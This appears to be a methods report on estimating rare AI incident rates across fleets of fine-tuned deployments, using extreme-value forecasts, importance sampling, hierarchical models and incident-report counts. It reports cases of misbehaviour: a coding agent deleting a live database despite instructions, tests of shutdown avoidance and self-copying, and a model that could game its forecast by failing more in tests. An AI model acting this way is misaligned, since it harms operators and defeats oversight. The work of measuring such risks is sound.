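A tester can learn more from tests that produced no incidents by measuring how close each query came to causing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A model that refuses a request once may comply with it one time in 10,000, and testers can measure or approximate this probability even when no test produced an incident.

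The method converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and looks at the highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that these should often follow a simple pattern. If $Q(n)$ is the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

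Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to a larger $n$, and convert the result back with $p = e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}$.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. The corresponding scores are −2.63 and −1.53, so each tenfold increase in $n$ adds 1.10. Extending the line gives one query in 10,000 with a probability above 22%, and one in 100,000 with a probability above 60%. A test with one answer to each of 1,000 queries would find no incident about nine times in ten. If the line holds, 100,000 queries would cause about nine incidents.

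In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all seeking instructions for making it. They used tests on 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the real value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. To save computation, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful answer in most of these experiments. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers and checked for a key word, and the forecasts were also accurate.

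In another experiment, which more closely resembles a fleet, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer uses to turn a general model into, say, a sales or medical assistant. Under each prompt, they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. When no prompt in the test set made the model prefer the bad answer, the forecast of how many prompts would do so was typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the bell-curve method. A host could use the same approach to forecast how bad its worst agent configurations are. However, all 100,000 configurations in the experiment shared one set of model parameters, and a multiple-choice answer may not match what an agent would do.

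The forecasts covered up to three orders of magnitude more queries than the tests. A year of the invented fleet's use is 1.2 billion sessions, about 830 times the number tested, which is within that range. A difference between the kinds of sessions tested and the kinds in use would be a bigger problem. Jones and colleagues state that they studied only an increase in the number of queries, not a change in what users ask.

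Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in one example with Qwen3-0.6B. One likely cause is a rare kind of prompt missing from the small test set, because a line fitted to common prompts carries no information about it.

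### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Measuring an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 by simple repetition takes tens of thousands of answers per query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number with *importance sampling*, sampling from a process where the rare event is common and then correcting for the difference.

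They make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity that shifts it away from refusing. The copy answers the query $k$ times, and a judge marks each answer $x_i$ as harmful ($h = 1$) or not ($h = 0$). If $p(x_i)$ is the probability that the original model would have given that answer and $u(x_i)$ the probability for the unsafe copy, the estimate is

$$\hat q = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{u(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

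If the copy gives a particular harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it once in 100,000 times, each occurrence from the copy counts as one ten-thousandth of an incident. If the copy differs too much from the original, a few answers that count for much more than the rest make the estimate erratic. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models, or let the copy write only the first words of an answer and the original write the rest.

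On 313 harmful requests, this method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It needed only 500 answers to measure a probability of about one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would include no harmful ones 95% of the time. Repeated sampling can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more after 1,000 answers per request.

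Small changes in wording greatly affected the chance of a harmful answer. For Phi-4, one rewording of a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised that chance from about one in a million to 19%. To test whether estimates for some queries could predict the risk from others, Angell and colleagues reworded 309 requests 25 times each and randomly put 30% of the 7,725 versions in a test set. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of test queries with a probability of harm no higher than $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. This formula closely predicted the worst case among the other 70%. But most of those "unseen" queries were rewordings of requests also in the test set, so the experiment did not test new subjects.

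The method needs the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) needed only prompts and responses to estimate the chance of extremely long or repetitive output, with as few as 200 queries. However, their prompts are artificial, and they warn against treating the results as deployment rates.

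Efficient methods can also miss rare incidents, as ordinary tests do. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in very small models. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Schwarzer and Niekum also object that, for agents, deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test.

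### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model to make forecasts more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks at random into a small test set and a large set that stands in for deployment. They apply Jones and colleagues' method to the small set, compare the forecast with the highest scores in the large set, and adjust the model to reduce the error.

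In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to trick it. On passwords not used in training, the new method cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60, while ordinary training to lower the risk cut it by a factor of less than 6. In the other experiment, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. The new method cut the error by a factor of 14 and ordinary training by a factor of 15, but the new method did better after a simple statistical correction to both forecasts.

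If a forecast is too low, the model can make it accurate by failing more often in the test. To prevent this, the method blocks any adjustment that would raise a task's score. In a password experiment that omitted this safeguard and kept the same split throughout, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The safeguard is imperfect because all the scores depend on the same parameters, so lowering one can raise another. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore measured the risk separately, and in the password game with the safeguard, it fell sharply.

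A host could train its base model this way before customers adapt it. Whether the benefit would survive the customers' own fine-tuning is unknown.

### Does the tail carry over to fine-tuned models?

Fitting a separate line to each of 5,550 deployments would take a lot of work. Fitting one to the base model and using it for every model made from it would take much less, but the evidence so far is discouraging. A gentler version of Schwarzer and Niekum's training, meant to change the password model as little as possible, hardly changed its behaviour on ordinary prompts but reduced its highest chance of leaking a password by a factor of about 400 on average. Two models can therefore behave almost identically in normal use and have very different worst cases.

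That training targeted the worst cases directly, unlike a law firm's fine-tuning on contracts. But comparisons between separately developed models also suggest caution. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4 among models that all scored above 99.9%. Eshra and colleagues also found that the probability of extreme output varied substantially between models.

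The slope $a$ of the line might still carry over to fine-tuned models. If fine-tuning raises or lowers all the highest scores by about the same amount, only $b$ changes, and a short test of each fine-tuned model could measure it.

An experiment could settle this. A host would pick 30 fine-tuned models at random from one base model's family and score all of them, and the base, on the same 100,000 queries. For each fine-tuned model it would then make three forecasts of the highest scores:

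- from a line fitted to 1,000 queries on the base model, used unchanged
- from the base model's slope, with $b$ re-estimated from 100 queries on the fine-tuned model
- from a line fitted to 1,000 queries on the fine-tuned model itself

The remaining queries would show how far off each forecast was. If the second forecast did about as well as the third, the host could fit the slope once and test each deployment briefly. If only the third worked, every model would need its own full test. Scoring by the probability of one fixed harmful answer, as Jones and colleagues mostly did, would take little compute, about three million short computations. The host should then repeat the comparison with queries from each deployment's own traffic, because a line that carries over perfectly on shared queries could still fail when a hospital's staff and a bank's customers ask different things.

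## Estimating untested deployments with a hierarchical model

The host in the example has tested 200 deployments and left 5,350 untested. It can use survey weights to estimate a fleet total, but not to estimate any particular untested deployment. The weights also don't use most of the host's records, such as each deployment's base model and tools. A hierarchical model can use those records to estimate untested deployments, but it requires stronger assumptions.

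### Shared, separate and partly pooled rates

The 70 tested deployments in group C had 28 incidents in 140,000 sessions. If the host assumes they all have the same rate, the estimate for each is 20 per 100,000 sessions. This assumption, called *complete pooling*, ignores the large differences between fine-tuned models. If the host instead estimates every deployment separately, about 55 of the 70 get a rate of zero based on only 2,000 sessions each, and the untested ones get no estimate.

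*Partial pooling* is a compromise that moves each deployment's estimate from its own record towards the group's average. The less data a deployment has, the further its estimate moves. The table compares the three methods, with rates per 100,000 sessions.

| Incidents in 2,000 sessions | Tested deployments, on average | One shared rate | Separate rates | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 20 | 0 | 7.7 |
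| 1 | 8 or 9 | 20 | 50 | 38 |
| 2 | 3 | 20 | 100 | 69 |
| 3 | 1 or 2 | 20 | 150 | 100 |
| 4 or more | 1 or 2 | 20 | 200 or more | 131 or more |
| Not tested | – | 20 | None | 20 |

For the tested deployments, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 40 per 100,000 with one shared rate, 32 with separate rates and 25 with partial pooling.

### The gamma–Poisson model

The estimates in the last column come from a model with two levels. At the upper level, each deployment has its own incident rate $r$, drawn from a gamma distribution with shape $a$ and inverse scale $b$. This distribution has density proportional to $r^{a-1}e^{-br}$, mean $a/b$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{a}/b$. At the lower level, the number of incidents in $n$ sessions of a deployment with rate $r$ follows a Poisson distribution with mean $nr$.

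Group C has a mean of 20 per 100,000, or 0.0002 per session, and a standard deviation twice as large. The ratio of the mean to the standard deviation is $\sqrt{a} = 0.5$, so $a = 0.25$. Dividing $a$ by the mean gives $b = 0.25/0.0002 = 1{,}250$.

Suppose the host then finds $x$ incidents in $n$ sessions. The probability of that count is proportional to $r^x e^{-nr}$. Multiplying it by the prior density gives

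$$r^{a-1}e^{-br} \times r^{x}e^{-nr} = r^{a+x-1}e^{-(b+n)r}$$

which is another gamma distribution, with $a + x$ in place of $a$ and $b + n$ in place of $b$. Its mean is

$$\hat r = \frac{a+x}{b+n}$$

The prior therefore has the same effect as a quarter of an incident in 1,250 earlier sessions. A deployment with no incidents in 2,000 sessions gets an estimated rate of $0.25/3{,}250$, or 7.7 per 100,000. One with three incidents in 2,000 sessions gets $3.25/3{,}250$, or 100 per 100,000, instead of the raw 150. The 95% interval for that second estimate is still very wide, roughly 22 to 230 per 100,000.

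The formula is also a weighted average of the deployment's own rate, which has weight $n/(n+b)$, and the group's mean, which has the rest. In group C the deployment's own rate gets 62% of the weight. A group A deployment has five times as many tested sessions, but its own rate gets only 44%, because $b$ is 12,500 in that group. The weight depends on how many incidents the host could expect to see, and 10,000 sessions at group A's average rate produce only 0.2.

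An untested deployment has no record, so the distribution for its incident rate is the prior. The mean rate for group C is 20 per 100,000, but half the deployments have a rate below about 3.5, and one in 40 has a rate above 137. About 5% of the group (about 240 deployments) have rates above 100 per 100,000, and they cause about 38% of the group's incidents. The host can't tell from the prior which deployments these are.

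To estimate how many deployments exceed a limit, the host should add up each one's probability of exceeding it. Counting the deployments whose estimates exceed 100 would give too low a number, even among those tested. Partial pooling makes the estimates less spread out than the true rates, so on average only one or two of the 70 have an estimate above 100, while three or four have a true rate that high.

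All these numbers use the true $a$ and $b$, which a real host has to estimate. A shortcut called *empirical Bayes* finds the values that best fit the counts and then treats them as known. A fully Bayesian analysis puts priors on $a$ and $b$ and includes the uncertainty about them in every result. That uncertainty is considerable, because even if the host knew group C's mean exactly, 70 tested deployments would typically give a 95% interval for $a$ of about 0.1 to 0.6.

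### Adding what the host knows about each deployment

So far, two untested deployments in the same group get the same estimate, even if one is a recipe assistant and the other can make payments. A regression on the logarithm of the rate can separate them:

$$\log r_i = \mu + u_{\text{base}(i)} + v_{\text{variant}(i)} + w_{\text{operator}(i)} + \beta_1\,\text{method}_i + \beta_2\,\text{tools}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

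Here $\mu$ is the overall level, and $u$, $v$ and $w$ are the effects of the base model, the fine-tuned variant and the operator. The terms with $\beta$ describe how the developer tuned the model and which tools it can use, and $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything the host has not recorded. Effects that add on the log scale multiply the rate, so a coefficient of 0.69 for access to payments doubles the rate.

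The variant effects are *nested* within the base models, since each variant comes from one base model. Partial pooling now happens at every level. An untested deployment of a thoroughly tested variant gets an estimate close to that variant's average. If the variant is untested, the estimate moves towards the average for its base model. If the base model is also untested, the estimate moves towards the average for all base models.

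Suppose the log rates in a group have a variance of 1.6, of which base models account for 0.4, variants for 0.5 and everything else for 0.7. If we know nothing about a deployment's ancestry, the 95% range for its rate runs from about a twelfth of the median to 12 times the median. Knowing its variant's typical rate would narrow the range considerably, but it would still extend a factor of about 5 above and below that typical rate.

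One coefficient for "fine-tuned" is probably too simple, because the same training can affect different kinds of work differently. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. They tested it in five business settings, and its average success rate rose by 14.5 percentage points in banking support but only 3.9 in retail. Even in banking, it did worse after training on 28 of the 104 tasks. These are success rates rather than incident rates, but if incidents followed a similar pattern, the hierarchical model would need a term that lets the effect of tuning vary with the field of work. Estimating each added term also requires data, and the host's test found only 78 incidents.

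### From separate rates to a fleet total

To estimate the fleet total with an interval, the host simulates the fleet many times:

1. It draws one plausible set of values for all the shared quantities, including the overall level, the effects and the spreads.
2. It draws a rate for each tested deployment from a distribution that takes account of its own test results.
3. It draws a rate for each untested deployment from the distribution for its recorded features.
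4. It multiplies each rate by that deployment's monthly sessions and adds up the results.

After several thousand rounds, the average of the totals is the estimate, and the middle 95% of them form the interval. Also drawing a Poisson count of incidents in each round would give an interval for the number that actually occur in a month, which in this fleet would be barely wider.

In each round, all the deployments of a base model must share one draw of its effect. If the host drew the effect separately for each deployment, high and low values would cancel out and the interval would be too narrow. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) likewise notes that when results on benchmark tasks are positively correlated, assuming independence understates the variance of their average.

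Exponentiating the average log rate gives the median rate, which in a skewed distribution is much lower than the mean. If the log rates in group C followed a normal distribution with a variance of 1.6, the median would be about 9 per 100,000, while the mean is 20. A host that added up the medians would forecast about 900 incidents a month for the group instead of 2,000. Adding up simulated rates avoids this underestimate.

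For the fleet total, the simple model without features has no advantage over survey weights. The host has to estimate each group's mean from the same 200 deployments, so the standard error of the total is 814 incidents a month, the same as from the survey formula. It would be about 290 if the host already knew each group's mean and spread. Any improvement has to come from the recorded features. If they explained half the variance between deployments in groups B and C, the standard error would fall to about 710 at best, because the host would also have to estimate the features' coefficients. The hierarchical model is more useful for questions that survey weights can't answer, such as which untested deployments to inspect first.

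### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

AI evaluators have started using hierarchical models, mostly to analyse benchmark scores. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute. Its models group questions into subject areas and subject areas into broader domains, with partial pooling linking the levels. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an accuracy of 47% in coding and 84% in reasoning. The overall estimate is halfway between the two, although the reasoning tests had more than five times as many questions.

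Weighting the domains equally is reasonable for measuring general ability. For estimating a fleet's incident rate, it would repeat the mistake of averaging over deployments regardless of traffic, so a host using such software has to apply its own exposure weights afterwards.

Another example in HiBayES is closer to incident data. Four AI models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for AI agents, and mostly either passed every attempt at a task or failed every one. A statistical model with one success rate for all tasks of the same difficulty fitted this pattern poorly. A *beta-binomial* model, which gives each task its own success rate, fitted better. It is the counterpart of the gamma–Poisson model, used when the data are successes out of a fixed number of attempts.

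The main alternative to a hierarchical model is the *cluster bootstrap*, which needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The analyst would draw deployments at random from the tested sample, allowing repeats and keeping every session from each, then recalculate the rate. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the rate varies. A hierarchical bootstrap also redraws the sessions within each deployment, which generally gives wider intervals, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026). Both methods fail when the sample contains no incidents, because every redrawn sample then has a rate of zero. The same paper tests a version that adds an artificial individual to the data, and something similar might help here.

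*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compared the cluster bootstrap with a hierarchical model on question-and-answer benchmarks and an agent benchmark. The bootstrap's estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped the agents were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This is encouraging for a host with few tests per deployment, though stable estimates can still be wrong.

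*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is its performance on all similar questions. The paper applied hierarchical regressions to 22 language models on three benchmarks. For generalized accuracy, the regressions gave narrower intervals than simpler methods but required more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check. A host must likewise choose whether to estimate the incident rate of the 200 tested deployments or that of the whole fleet.

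These regressions can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on a single question. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, has an example in which the models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of tasks. On word problems about tables, they were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On logic puzzles, the pattern was reversed. Two groups of deployments with equal average incident rates could differ in the same way, and finding the deployments with high rates would help only in the group where rates vary widely between deployments.

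Ignoring the levels can make a result look far too precise. In a simulated example, Milletarì and Kundu had an agent attempt 20 tasks 20 times each. The correct standard error for its average success rate was 0.073, but treating the 400 attempts as independent tasks gave 0.025.

With few attempts per task, the shape of the distribution becomes important. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) estimated how AI models would do over 60 attempts at a task from only five. Using the raw rates works badly because a model that succeeds on all five attempts appears certain to succeed on all 60. The paper instead fitted a *beta mixture*, a blend of up to four beta distributions of success rates, which can have several peaks. On 3,600 science questions, this cut the average error from 13.7 percentage points to 1.4. On two collections of mathematics problems, with 30 to 53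 tasks per test, it cut the error by a little more than half. The gain may have been larger on the science questions partly because there were many more tasks from which to learn the distribution, though the models and the difficulty also differed. Direct counting was more accurate once there were as many attempts as the forecast covered.

Tironi and colleagues also treated differently worded prompts, rather than tasks, as the units. With 300 observed answers on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, the mixture's estimate of how scores vary across prompts had an error of 3.7 points, compared with 8.5 for a similar method. These prompts resemble a fleet of agents that run on one model under different instructions. However, the experiment varied only the prompt, and it measured correct answers rather than incidents.

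Longjohn and colleagues fitted a beta-binomial model to the data closest in structure to a fleet of fine-tunes, an image benchmark in which developers fine-tune each base model separately for each task. Every score therefore belongs to a different adapted model. But every base model gets the same training data for a task, whereas customers use their own data, and the scores again measure accuracy rather than incident rates.

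All these studies pool tasks, questions, prompts or models. None pools deployments run by different operators or measures events as rare as 5 in 100,000 sessions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, list statistical models of incidents across fleets of agents as a research direction, but note that field records rarely include exposure, which such a model requires. The mathematics should also apply to fleets, but nobody has shown how accurate its predictions for untested deployments would be.

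### The same problem in nuclear power plants

Nuclear safety analysts have long used this kind of model. A pump at one plant may run for years without failing, and plants differ in how they use and maintain their equipment. Analysts therefore use the records of many plants to estimate a distribution of failure rates, which serves as the prior for each plant. They can use the gamma–Poisson model for failures while running, with hours of operation as the exposure, and the beta-binomial model for failures to start, with attempted starts as the trials.

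Pooling improves the estimates for the industry as a whole, but not for every plant. For motor-driven pumps that fail while running, a plant's own record has been a better guide than the pooled estimate at about a third of plants. Similarly, in group C of the invented fleet, partial pooling has a larger expected squared error than the raw rate for about 42% of deployments. Nearly all of these have true rates below 2 per 100,000, so a raw estimate of zero is almost right and pooling adds only a small error. The other 20 or so have true rates above 250 per 100,000, which pooling underestimates. The host should therefore investigate any deployment with a very high raw rate before accepting its pooled estimate.

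The nuclear analysts have the advantage of a complete list of plants, whose operators record failures and running hours. Pumps also do much the same job at every plant, whereas an agent's operator can give it any job. A model host can compile a similar list and similar exposure records for its own customers, but the publisher of an open-weight model has neither.

### Untested deployments that differ from the tested ones

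The model assumes that an untested deployment resembles tested ones with the same recorded features. If operators with worse deployments refuse testing, as in the earlier example, the estimate for group C will still be too low unless some recorded feature distinguishes those deployments.

A regression also gives an estimate for combinations of features that nobody has tested. If no tested agent could make payments, the data contain no information about the effect of payment access, and its coefficient comes entirely from the prior. The host can check for this by calculating what share of the fleet's sessions comes from deployments with no close match in the sample. A share of 2% is a small problem unless those deployments are unusually dangerous, but if the share is 30%, the host should test some of them before trusting the total.

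The recorded features also have to be current. Pan and colleagues warn that changing a prompt, model, tool or workflow can invalidate evidence from the earlier configuration, so a deployment tested in March may no longer match its recorded features in June.

### Too few base models

Thousands of deployments may be built on a handful of base models, which makes the standard deviation between base models hard to estimate. With four base models in the sample, its 95% interval would run from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate, even if the host had measured each base model's average log rate perfectly. With 30, it would run from 0.8 to 1.34 times the estimate.

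This matters most when a new base model arrives. If the standard deviation is 0.5 on the log scale, as estimated, the new model's typical rate should lie within a factor of 2.7 of the average. If the standard deviation is instead at the top of its interval, as calculated from four base models, the rate could differ from the average by a factor of nearly 40. The forecast then depends largely on the prior for the standard deviation, and directly testing a few deployments of the new model would improve it more than any refinement of the statistics.

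### Predicting deployments left out of the fit

The most direct check is to hide some of the test results from the model. The host sets aside a random fifth of the tested deployments, fits the model to the rest, and predicts the number of incidents in each hidden deployment. It repeats this until every tested deployment has been hidden once. About 95% of the hidden results should fall inside their 95% prediction intervals, or slightly more because incident counts are whole numbers.

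If the host wants to predict rates for a new base model, it should instead leave out all the deployments of one base model at a time. A hierarchical model can easily pass the test with randomly hidden deployments and still fail this one, because a randomly hidden deployment usually shares its base model with some of the deployments used for the fit.

Both checks are weak tests of the tail. If the rates in group C follow a lognormal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the gamma, a sample of 70 deployments would include 53 without incidents on average, compared with 55 under the gamma. Chance alone moves that number by three or four. But across the whole group, the lognormal implies about four deployments with rates above 500 per 100,000, while the gamma implies fewer than one. The host should therefore fit both distributions and report both results.

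Neither curve allows for a separate cluster of faulty deployments, such as the 1% fault described earlier. A mixture model could include one, but if the sample misses all the faulty deployments, the usual statistical criteria will favour the model without it. The host can still add a faulty cluster by hand to see how much it would change the total.

### Changing the prior on the spread

Because the counts provide so little information about the spread between deployments, the host should repeat the analysis with different priors for that spread. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does this for the failure rates of AI agents by refitting a hierarchical model under 32 prior settings and reporting the range of the resulting averages. This range shows how much the averages depend on the prior, but it leaves out sampling error, so it can't replace an ordinary interval.

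The next table applies the idea to group C, using values of $a$ across the interval that 70 deployments would typically give. The mean is 20 per 100,000 in every row, so the group's expected total stays at 2,000 incidents a month.

| Shape $a$ | Standard deviation, as a multiple of the mean | Estimate after 0 incidents | Estimate after 3 incidents | Deployments above 100 per 100,000 | Their share of incidents |
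|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 4 | 124 | 290 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 7.7 | 100 | 240 | 38% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 12 | 72 | 100 | 13% |

A host can largely ignore the choice if it wants only the total, but not if it is deciding whether to search for the worst deployments, which may cause either an eighth or two-thirds of the group's incidents.

Default priors are suspect for the same reason. In the coding and reasoning example, Luettgau and colleagues used a prior that put the standard deviation between domains almost certainly below 0.2 in log-odds. The two domains turned out to differ by about 1.8. Thousands of answers were enough to override the prior, but a few dozen incidents might not be, and the estimates would then make the deployments look far more alike than they are.

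A confident prior can also determine the conclusion by itself. Longjohn and colleagues simulated two AI models, the second slightly better on one of three tasks. The bootstrap could not establish a difference, while the hierarchical model correctly identified the second AI model as better. But its prior already favoured that answer. It was centred on 50% accuracy for the first AI model and 52.5% for the second, and counted as much as about 4,000 earlier questions for each. Rerunning the analysis with the same prior for both would have shown how much of the conclusion came from the data.

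## Estimating the rate from incident reports

Tests and hierarchical models start from deployments that someone could access, whereas incident reports can come from any deployment in the fleet, including those whose operators would never let a tester in. But most incidents are never reported, so the host has to estimate how many are missing.

The *reporting probability* is the chance that an incident that occurred reaches a given reporting system. It links the number of reports to the incident rate:

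$$\text{expected reports} = \text{exposure} \times \text{incident rate} \times \text{reporting probability}$$

Suppose operators in the invented fleet send the host 235 reports in a month of 100 million sessions. If operators report 5% of incidents, the fleet had $235/0.05 = 4{,}700$ incidents, or 4.7 per 100,000 sessions. If they report 10%, the fleet had 2,350 incidents, and if they report 1%, it had 23,500. The host can't tell from the reports alone which estimate is right, because half the incident rate with twice the reporting probability would produce the same number of reports.

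Collecting more reports would barely reduce the uncertainty. The 95% interval for a Poisson count of 235 is about 206 to 267, which at a reporting probability of 5% means 4,100 to 5,300 incidents. A year of reports would narrow that interval but not the tenfold range.

The equation also assumes that every report describes a separate, real incident. If a fifth of the 235 reports were duplicates or false alarms, the estimate at 5% would fall to 3,760.

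Using a single reporting probability for the whole fleet can hide large differences between operators. Large operators may have staff who look for problems and know whom to tell, while a small operator may never notice that a file is missing. The next table uses assumed reporting probabilities of 10%, 5% and 2% for the three groups.

| Group | True incidents | Reporting probability | Reports | Estimate if the host assumes 5% everywhere |
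|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 | 10% | 120 | 2,400 |
| B | 1,500 | 5% | 75 | 1,500 |
| C | 2,000 | 2% | 40 | 800 |
| Fleet | 4,700 | 5% | 235 | 4,700 |

The total is right because 5% happens to be the true average. But group C, which causes the most incidents, appears to cause the fewest, so a host that used its reports to decide where to inspect first would inspect group C last.

### How many drug side effects go unreported

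Drug regulators collect voluntary reports of side effects, and medical researchers have measured how many side effects go unreported. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, in which the median under-reporting rate was 94%. If 94% of the host's incidents also went unreported, its 235 reports would mean about 3,900 incidents. At 96%, they would mean about 5,900, so when most incidents go unreported, a small error in the under-reporting rate changes the estimate a lot.

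Even serious harms can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, of which only 4% were reported to the national programme. But at one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs had a report on file, as did 47.5% of 80 patients with anaphylaxis. A host therefore can't safely apply a reporting probability from another setting, even for a similar kind of harm.

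Reporting is much more complete in some industries. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator. Most of those reports come from one central system, and at least ten others supply the rest. At that reporting probability, an error of five percentage points changes the estimated total by only about 5%, whereas an error of four points could change the invented fleet's total fivefold.

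Measuring the reporting probability requires a more thorough count to compare with the reports. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) makes this comparison for two eye medicines. It compares the side effects in voluntary reports, per 10,000 daily doses sold, with those in a study that actively looked for side effects, per 10,000 daily doses used. A host could get a more thorough count by searching a random sample of its own sessions, as a later section explains, or fall back on expert estimates of the reporting probability.

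The answer may not stay correct for long. Wei and Heim point out that the prospect of fines can deter people from reporting to a regulator. If a regulator began fining operators for incidents they had reported, the number of reports might fall even if the agents deleted as many files as before.

### What the public collections count

Several organisations publish collections of AI incidents, drawn mostly from news coverage. The AI Incident Database groups public reports about the same event into one incident. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers news stories automatically and also includes hazards, meaning potential dangers.

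MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify incidents from the AI Incident Database, so it is not a separate source of incidents. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot check of ten incidents in which two expert reviewers agreed only modestly on how severe the harm was (0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Counting only the "severe" incidents therefore adds another source of error.

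Entries in these collections can represent very different amounts of harm. In their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that these entries represented two harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase in conversations came from two entries that summarised wider patterns instead of describing single cases.

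News coverage also favours well-known companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and companies' official disclosures, warns that incident databases miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking organisations. A small firm whose fine-tuned assistant deletes a customer's folder is unlikely to make the news. These databases probably don't record incidents from most of the deployments in group C.

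The collection closest to this subject covers AI agents. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, and found 602 candidate events. Merging duplicates left 487 records. A record can cover a single event or a whole campaign, regardless of the number of victims.

Most of these records do not describe actual harm. For example, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but no customer is known to have lost any. One exception is a coding agent on the software platform Replit that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The table shows how much the share of records with actual harm depends on how the event became public.

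| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed to or by the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve real harm. If security researchers had published twice as many demonstrations, that share would have been lower without any agent becoming safer. Kumar and colleagues state that "no count in this paper estimates incidence, prevalence, vendor risk, or control efficacy."

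Even a complete list of incidents would not give a rate without a measure of exposure. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, notes that if reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, detection or reporting may have improved, or people may be using twice as many systems. He treats self-driving cars as an exception because regulators can learn both the number of crashes and the miles driven.

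Elsewhere it can be unclear what to count for the denominator. For a hospital's AI, Santoro considers counting the model's outputs, the decisions clinicians make with its help, or the patient encounters in which it is active. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the same injuries could give rates that differ by a factor of hundreds, depending on the unit chosen. A host can use its session count as the denominator for its own fleet, but the public databases have no comparable count for AI systems worldwide.

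### Comparing one period with another

An analyst who doesn't know the reporting probability can still estimate whether the incident rate has risen or fallen, if that probability has stayed the same. Suppose the host's reports double from 235 to 470 while its traffic grows from 100 million to 250 million sessions a month. Reports per 100 million sessions have fallen from 235 to 188, so the incident rate has fallen by 20% if the reporting probability is unchanged.

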